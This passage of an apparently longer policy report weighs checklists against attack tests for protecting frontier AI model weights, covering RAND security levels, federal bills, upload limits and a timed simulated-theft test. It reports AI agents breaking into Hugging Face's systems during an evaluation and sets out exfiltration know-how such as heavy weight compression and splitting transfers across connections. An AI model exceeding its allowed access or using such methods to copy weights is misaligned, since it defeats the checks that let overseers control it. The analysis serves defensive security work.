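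The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out the code's security measures. A developer first states which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It then adopts safeguards from an appendix, such as keeping a register of every place where the weights are stored, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The chapter exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

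The same appendix covers how the developer makes sure the safeguards work. It lists independent outside reviews and red-teaming that looks for gaps in network and physical access, along with monitoring software and staff to read its alerts. This is the closest any of the three rules comes to the attack tests that European banks undergo. But the chapter doesn't set a minimum length for the attack or a standard for the testers' skill, and a developer doesn't fail if the testers reach the weights.

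An earlier draft of the code named the third of RAND's five security levels as the minimum, while the final version lets each developer set its own goal. That makes the code easier to apply to different companies, but two labs that both comply could be defending against quite different attackers.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines each security level by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. It describes each attacker by its people, time and money.

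| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker has to spend on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist's skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
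| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For the first four levels, the system should "likely" stop the attacker, while SL5 requires only that it could plausibly do so. The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4.

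The levels are defined by outcomes, but a lab can't test whether it has reached SL5 by staging an attack with a thousand spies, so Nevo and colleagues also give a set of recommended controls as a benchmark for each level. To work out these controls, they identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. Their most urgent advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside red teams that realistically imitate the relevant attackers.

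A lab that claims to be "at SL3" could therefore mean that it has all the recommended controls or that it can actually hold off a criminal syndicate. The federal cases give plenty of reasons not to treat these as the same. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security had strong login controls, but its testers bypassed them.

The benchmarks can also go out of date as attackers become more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If one skilled person with $10,000 can now do what used to take a team, the controls that RAND recommended for SL2 in 2024 may no longer stop an SL2 attacker, even though the definition of SL2 is still right.

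### From levels to standards and tests

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn a security level into a standard. Its first version contains 43 controls for SL5, the top level. They concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, because a lab that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to plan these things years in advance, and a data center is hard to redesign once construction has begun.

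Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a document that adapts NIST's catalogue of controls to a particular use. This saves a lot of work, since many security staff and auditors already know the catalogue. It also means that the most ambitious level, which RAND defined entirely by the attacker, is turning into a list of controls like those that inspectors general check. Even if the list is very good, a lab that completed it would still need other evidence that it could resist a top-priority operation by a major state.

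Attack tests could provide part of that evidence, but test teams can be much smaller than the attackers that labs may face. The EU's rules for banks allow teams as small as three people, who would do 36 person-weeks of work in a 12-week attack, or about 0.7 person-years. RAND's SL4 attacker has 100 people for a year, which is more than 140 times as much work. If the small team reached a lab's weights from outside, the lab would clearly be below SL4, and below SL3 too. If the team failed, we would learn little about whether the lab meets SL4. Giving testers a foothold or the network's design narrows the difference, but nobody knows by how much.

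RAND has since extended the approach to training secrets. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes five "insight security levels", matched to the same five kinds of attacker. Each level describes the security a company would probably need to protect a secret against that kind of attacker, but the levels don't prescribe which secrets should get that protection.

Someone would also have to check whether labs meet a standard. Another RAND report describes four arrangements: standards that the government enforces on high-risk developers, a government program (similar to FedRAMP) that authorizes developers for federal use, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation with more help from the government.

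### What the labs say about themselves

Leading labs' safety frameworks already contain security promises. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared companies' public documents with the third draft of the EU code. For most of the measures, they found relevant statements from at least five companies. So most of the code's measures are things that part of the industry had already said it did or would do. The comparison didn't check whether companies did what they said. Inspectors general give a policy that exists on paper level 2 on their scale.

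The promises also differ in how they describe the attacker. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, along with its model Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, including organized criminals, from stealing the model's weights, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework that year recommended RAND's security levels, up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's framework listed security controls and called for outside auditors to check them. Labs revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 versions may not match what they promise now.

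Labs also hold ordinary security certifications. Anthropic and OpenAI advertise SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls, and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security risks. Because outsiders conduct these reviews, they are better evidence than a company's own policy, but they are still compliance ratings in the sense used for federal agencies. A certificate for the service that handles customers' conversations also may not cover the machines on which researchers train the next model.

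The labs' actual security levels are harder to find out. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, gives only the speaker's personal estimate, because the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". No leading lab seems to have published a full account of an outside team's test attack on its network, including the testers' goals, the help they received and how long it took anyone to notice them. British bank regulators, by contrast, publish anonymous summaries of such tests on banks.

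### Two things called red teaming

Labs publish a great deal about red teaming, but they usually mean tests of a model's behavior. In these tests, people try to make the model do something harmful, such as give instructions for a weapon, or measure whether it has a dangerous ability. Red teaming can also mean testing the company's network by trying to break in and take something. The EU's Safety and Security Chapter lists red teaming as one way to evaluate a model and, separately, as a way to find gaps in the developer's defenses.

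Strong refusals are hardly any evidence of strong security for a model's weights, or vice versa. A model might refuse every dangerous request while its weights sit on a server with a default password. A thief who copied the weights could then train the refusals away.

Most of the outside testing reported in the news is of models. METR, a nonprofit research organization, gets access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The labs also give METR computing credits, which raises a milder form of the worry about testers who depend on the organizations they test. The government's own model tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Executive Order 14409 also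 set up a classified government assessment of frontier models as part of an approach that is still largely voluntary.

Frontier developers have until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A White House body called the SI Force set this deadline, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The value of these audits for security depends on what the auditors must examine, because a safety auditor could spend all its time on models and never check the network.

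When the model is the attacker, a test of its abilities can also test a lab's security. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation was meant to measure the agents' abilities, but it also exposed weaknesses in the barriers around them. A lab whose models can do this has to defend its weights and internal systems against those models as well as against people.

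### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have responded with three major proposals, but none is law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's rules could stay in force.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What the government could do |
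|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse approval, which a developer would need before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models before release |

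The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The July text, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents. A Commerce Department official would have licensed and overseen the verifiers. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could have cost about $30 million. California's limit for a single violation is $1 million.

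The July bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a critical safety incident in that draft didn't have to cause actual harm. Such a definition could close the gap in the state laws, because a lab might then have to report a theft before anyone used the stolen model to hurt people.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the FRONTIER Act by turning evaluation into a licensing process. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. As with a federal system's authorization to operate, an official would make a decision before use. But that decision would be about the model, which can be safe to release even if its weights are easy to steal from the network that stores them.

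The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The earlier test matters for security because a model can attack systems while it is still inside the lab. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors' outline also includes incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Those powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

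All three proposals concentrate on evaluating models. A different House bill would have GAO audit the measures that protect the model weights themselves, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Having reviewed weapon systems, GAO would know to ask the labs for test results.

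## Should AI labs be judged by checklists, attack tests or both?

Regulators should probably use both checklists and attack tests. Inspectors general already consult penetration tests when they rate federal agencies, but each one decides how much a break-in counts. If labs were rated the same way, outsiders might not be able to interpret the result, even if it drew on a long list of controls and a yearly attack test.

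### The case for controls

Nobody prominent seems to argue for controls alone. Thiergart and colleagues come closest with their SL5 standard, which is a list of controls, but it keeps a NIST control that requires tests of whether someone could get data out. The lab decides how often to run those tests.

The best argument for controls is that some attacks are too rare or too slow for a test to include. A hostile government might tamper with a chip at the factory, and a red team can't easily imitate that in 12 weeks. The SL5 standard calls for physical inspection of critical hardware. It also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between a lab's sites, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. An inspector can check fairly quickly that both devices are installed.

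Such rules are also easier to enforce. A court can establish whether a lab installed two devices much more easily than whether it was "adequately protected" against foreign spies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and payment cards. It concludes that clear rules can make enforcement less subjective, but also reports one expert's warning that companies may treat such rules as a "check-the-box" exercise.

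Checking controls is an inexpensive way to assess security only if the checks are honest and the tools work. The Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, according to Mitch and colleagues, they found contractors that did not require a second form of identification at login and managed known flaws poorly. In the payment card industry, some of the scanners used for certification missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates.

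The federal record supports this position. Many of the known break-ins relied on old passwords, late repairs or missing tools, and existing requirements covered all of these. The British insurance figures also suggest that basic controls stop a good deal of ordinary crime. Commerce and Transportation hadn't completed their checklists, so their failing ratings aren't evidence against using them. The Interior Department does provide such evidence, because nearly all the passwords that the IG cracked there had complied with the password rule.

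### The case for attack tests

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on the five levels, makes one of the most ambitious proposals for attack tests in an essay for the think tank IFP. The National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The attackers would use physical intrusion, employees' login details and "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the maker. Labs would have to fix critical findings quickly. The essay also proposes many new controls, so Nevo isn't suggesting that tests should replace controls.

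The federal cases support the claims that a red team can find a path that everyone overlooked and can show whether anyone responds. An inspector checking the machines could have discovered that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no detection software on one of its networks. But it's hard to see how any inspection would have revealed that the government body in CISA's 2026 comparison would mark real alerts as false.

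The number of successful break-ins is weaker support for attack tests than it seems, because good red teams nearly always get in. It also doesn't show that testing improves security. The most relevant case on that question is the military command that fixed every vulnerability within 60 days, and the most discouraging is the weapon program that had corrected only 1 of 20. If a rule required attack tests but not repairs, labs could easily leave most of their vulnerabilities unfixed too.

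### The case for both

Mitch and colleagues describe the most detailed combined rule, a hypothetical US regime they call SAFE-AI. It sorts labs by the computing power they use to train a model.

| Training computation | What the lab would have to do |
|---|---|
| Under 10^23 operations | Register its models, meet baseline controls and certify this itself |
| 10^23 to 10^26 operations | Write a security plan for the baseline controls and undergo yearly audits |
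| Over 10^26 operations | Also plan for attacks by states, report continuously and undergo government penetration tests |

Labs in the top group would have to install controls and also achieve specific outcomes, such as preventing sophisticated state hackers from copying or tampering with the model weights. NSA or CISA teams could carry out the test attacks.

Checklists and attack tests work better together. A baseline of controls closes the easy paths, so testers can spend their time on the harder ones. If testers instead get in through a default password on the first morning, the lab has paid a lot to find a flaw that a scan could have found.

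The main danger is that the attack test becomes one more checklist item, as NIST's control on penetration testing already allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of labs' safety and security, and lists their becoming "a checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems to prevent. The Air Force's fast-track authorization offers some protection, because the official has to consider a test before signing.

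The federal record gives only indirect support for combining controls with attack tests, because nobody has compared similar organizations under controls alone, tests alone and both. Mitch and colleagues had the same problem with their seven regimes. They present SAFE-AI as one of several options and say the public data were too limited to show which approach produces the best security.

### How far do the federal lessons carry over?

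Labs differ from agencies in ways that sometimes favor controls and sometimes favor tests.

There are far fewer leading AI labs than federal agencies, which mostly favors attack tests. If a rule covered ten labs, a regulator could run an attack test on each every year with a fifth as many assessments as the Pentagon's test office drew on in fiscal 2018. But ten labs are too few to show statistically whether good test results lead to fewer thefts.

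A lab also has one asset, its model weights, that matters more than almost anything else it owns. It can keep the weights in a few places, while an agency has to protect payroll, email and perhaps hundreds of other systems. This makes both checklists and attack tests more useful, since a regulator can impose very strict controls on a few machines and testers have an obvious goal. It helps much less with training secrets, which may be short enough to send in an email.

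Labs' systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Yearly ratings can therefore be out of date for most of the year, and the results of an attack test run every three years can be out of date for even longer. Findings about controls built into hardware probably stay accurate longer.

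Labs can pay security staff much more than agencies can, so they may do better than the federal failures suggest. But well-paid people still make basic mistakes, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several at Anthropic in 2026. A badly configured website system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code product. In April, unauthorized users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself on the day its limited release began. None of these incidents was a theft of model weights, but a sensible checklist covers all three kinds of mistake.

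A lab has no inspector general either. Under the policy that introduced its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic itself evaluates whether its protections are good enough. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes the company's compliance, partly over which attackers the standard covers. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the company's systems, so the lack of an inspector general strengthens the case for independent checks of any kind.

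The most worrying difference is in who the attackers are. In December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Most test teams are far weaker than these services, so passing a test is weaker evidence of security for a lab than for an agency that only criminals are likely to attack. This is a strong reason to keep requiring controls even at labs that do well in tests.

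### AI is making attacks and tests cheaper

Most of the federal tests took skilled people weeks or months. AI agents can now do some of this work very cheaply.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that one version of an agent called ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour to run. The average American penetration tester earns about $125,000 a year, or roughly $60 an hour. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent took over four of the five machines on a test network for about $28.50. At that price, a weekly test would cost a lab about $1,500 a year.

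Attackers can use the same tools. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) found that agents spend much more when they fail. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a successful attempt cost an average of $0.44 and a failed one $3.47. If real networks are similar, good defenses would make each attempt cost an attacker about eight times as much, but the attacker could still afford thousands of attempts. These prices come from practice tasks without a security team fighting back, so an attack on a well-defended lab would surely cost more.

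On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (The Next Web, 2026). Classified systems normally need an authorization to operate, so Warner's claim, taken literally, would describe the biggest known gap between official approval and actual security. But TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* gives an unnamed official's more modest account, in which the model found vulnerabilities within hours.

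The test was an authorized internal exercise that combined Mythos with other tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was also arguing at the time for mandatory testing of models before release. We don't know which systems the testers attacked or what access they started with, so we can't add this test to the list of matched cases.

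If an attacker can find a new flaw in hours, a yearly checklist or attack test misses a lot, and how fast the defenders react becomes more important. Cheap automated tests help because they can be run more often, but they don't replace testers who phone the help desk or walk into the building.

### Timing a simulated theft of model weights

Model weights are unusually large for a secret, so their security can be tested more precisely than by asking attackers to break in. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) proposes limiting how much data can leave the servers that run a model. If the limit is low enough, even an attacker who controls those servers completely can't get the weights out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* includes a preliminary limit on outgoing data among its more than 100 security controls.

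Suppose a lab stores a model of 1 terabyte behind a hardware limit of 10 megabits a second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying the weights takes at least

8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds

or about 9.3 days. Testers now get control of a server behind the limit and start sending out a dummy file of the same size, so that the real weights never leave. Nobody warns the defenders. The lab passes if its staff notice the copying and stop it before it finishes.

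The rate limit is a control that an inspector can measure, but by itself it only delays a thief. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends setting it low enough that someone would have time to detect and prevent a theft, and an attack test measures whether anyone does. Thiergart and colleagues go further and would set the limit low enough to make theft infeasible "even if attempts go undetected".

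The published detection times give a rough idea of how hard the test is. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size, which cuts the copying time to about 14 hours.

| Case | Time to notice or respond | 9.3-day test | 14-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility, first break-in | 2 to 20 minutes | Pass | Pass |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, stolen records | 4 days | Pass | Fail |
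| Bureau of Industry and Security, intruders on two networks | About 9 days | Barely a pass | Fail |
| Federal agency in CISA's SILENTSHIELD test | Not noticed by the security center in about 5 months | Fail | Fail |

These cases involved different kinds of activity, and a large transfer might be easier to spot than a quiet intruder. But in SILENTSHIELD, the agency's tools missed 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon. If the afternoon lasted four hours, that traffic averaged about 4.4 megabits a second, nearly half the speed of the hypothetical theft.

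The factor of 16 comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can compress the weights much more and repair the damage later with some extra training. The researchers did this to a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with little loss of ability, and they think factors up to 100 are possible. At 100, the copying would take a little over two hours.

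They also give a formula for the thief's chance of finishing, (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 10 percent, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds 38 percent of the time, while one who needs 14 hours succeeds 94 percent of the time.

Both figures depend on a constant daily chance of detection, which favors a lab that doesn't watch the relevant traffic at all. On the other hand, labs often run models they have already compressed by a factor of two or four. If the lab's terabyte is already a quarter of the model's original size, a thief who can compress the original by a factor of 16 can shrink the terabyte only by another factor of four, and the copying takes 2.3 days.

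The lab could lower the limit, but slow defenders would need a very low one. Making the copying take five months would require a limit of about 0.6 megabits a second, or 39 kilobits a second (slower than an old dial-up modem) if the thief compresses the weights 16 times. Customers also need bandwidth, and according to a reply in the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, it is reasonably likely that a lab's normal traffic from its best model is about as large as the weights.

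There are some ways to limit outgoing data while still serving customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights, and suggests having the strongest model send only very short answers to a weaker one, which writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request.

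The test still covers only one way to steal the model weights. An employee could carry a terabyte out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, and a burglar could take the disks. If the lab keeps a second copy of the weights behind a separate 10-megabit-per-second limit, a thief who uses both connections needs only 4.6 days. A forgotten backup might have no limit. The limit also does little to protect training secrets, because a one-megabyte document could be sent out in under a second. The people who reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access didn't need to copy anything.

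### Choices for a testing rule

Mitch and colleagues note that government testers can draw on classified intelligence about foreign hackers, which private companies lack, and that they run longer campaigns than commercial testers, who typically spend two or three months. But government teams are short of staff, and labs may not want officials inside their networks.

Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the government's attackers work openly with the lab's defenders. This could build trust, but it can't show whether the defenders would notice an attack without help.

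The NSA also has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models and wants access to "all" of them, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A lab could reasonably ask for a guarantee that testers won't keep what they find. The program examines how well models can hack, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, so it can't replace tests of the labs' own defenses.

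Private companies that test AI labs might go easy on the labs paying them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that labs can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A regulator could also assign the testers itself and charge the labs a fee.

One simulated theft is weak evidence of how well a lab catches thefts. A lab that catches only half of all thefts will pass a single test half the time, but it has about a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row. To be 95 percent sure that a lab catches at least nine thefts in ten, a regulator would need to see 29 straight passes, which would take about seven months of weekly tests. So it makes sense to run small, cheap tests often and a full red-team exercise perhaps once a year, with extra tests after big changes such as a new data center.

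The simulated theft can have a pass mark because the regulator specifies the attacker, as nuclear regulators do. The mark should allow for the attacker compressing the stolen data, so 14 hours is more sensible than 9.3 days. For broad red-team exercises, it seems better to give a grade and penalize labs that don't fix what the testers find. If a lab could be fined just for losing, it would have an incentive to choose weak testers and exclude its least secure systems.

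Under SAFE-AI, a lab might get 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it and eventually halt its training or deployment of frontier models. The remedy after the simulated theft is more direct. A lab that took 20 days to notice the uncompressed copying would have to cut its bandwidth limit from 10 megabits a second to below 4.6. It could raise the limit again once its staff detected copying faster, which would give it a commercial reason to improve.

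Publishing results is awkward with so few labs. Mitch and colleagues propose a yearly report that doesn't name labs, along with public notices about labs that break the rules, but readers could often guess which of ten labs had done badly. Brundage and colleagues would publish redacted summaries and give the full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. At a minimum, a regulator could publish typical detection times and the share of reported problems that labs had fixed, once the fixes were done.

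Labs will also learn to recognize the test. If testers always send the same dummy file from the same server, the security team will write an alert for that file, much as the agency in SILENTSHIELD had learned to catch its usual red team. Testers should therefore vary the size, speed, route and timing of the transfer, and sometimes use a connection that the lab didn't list. The testers themselves should also rotate, as the Bank of England encourages banks' testers to do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Some preparation for the test would be welcome, since a lab that learned to stop any unexplained transfer within an hour would also be harder to steal from.
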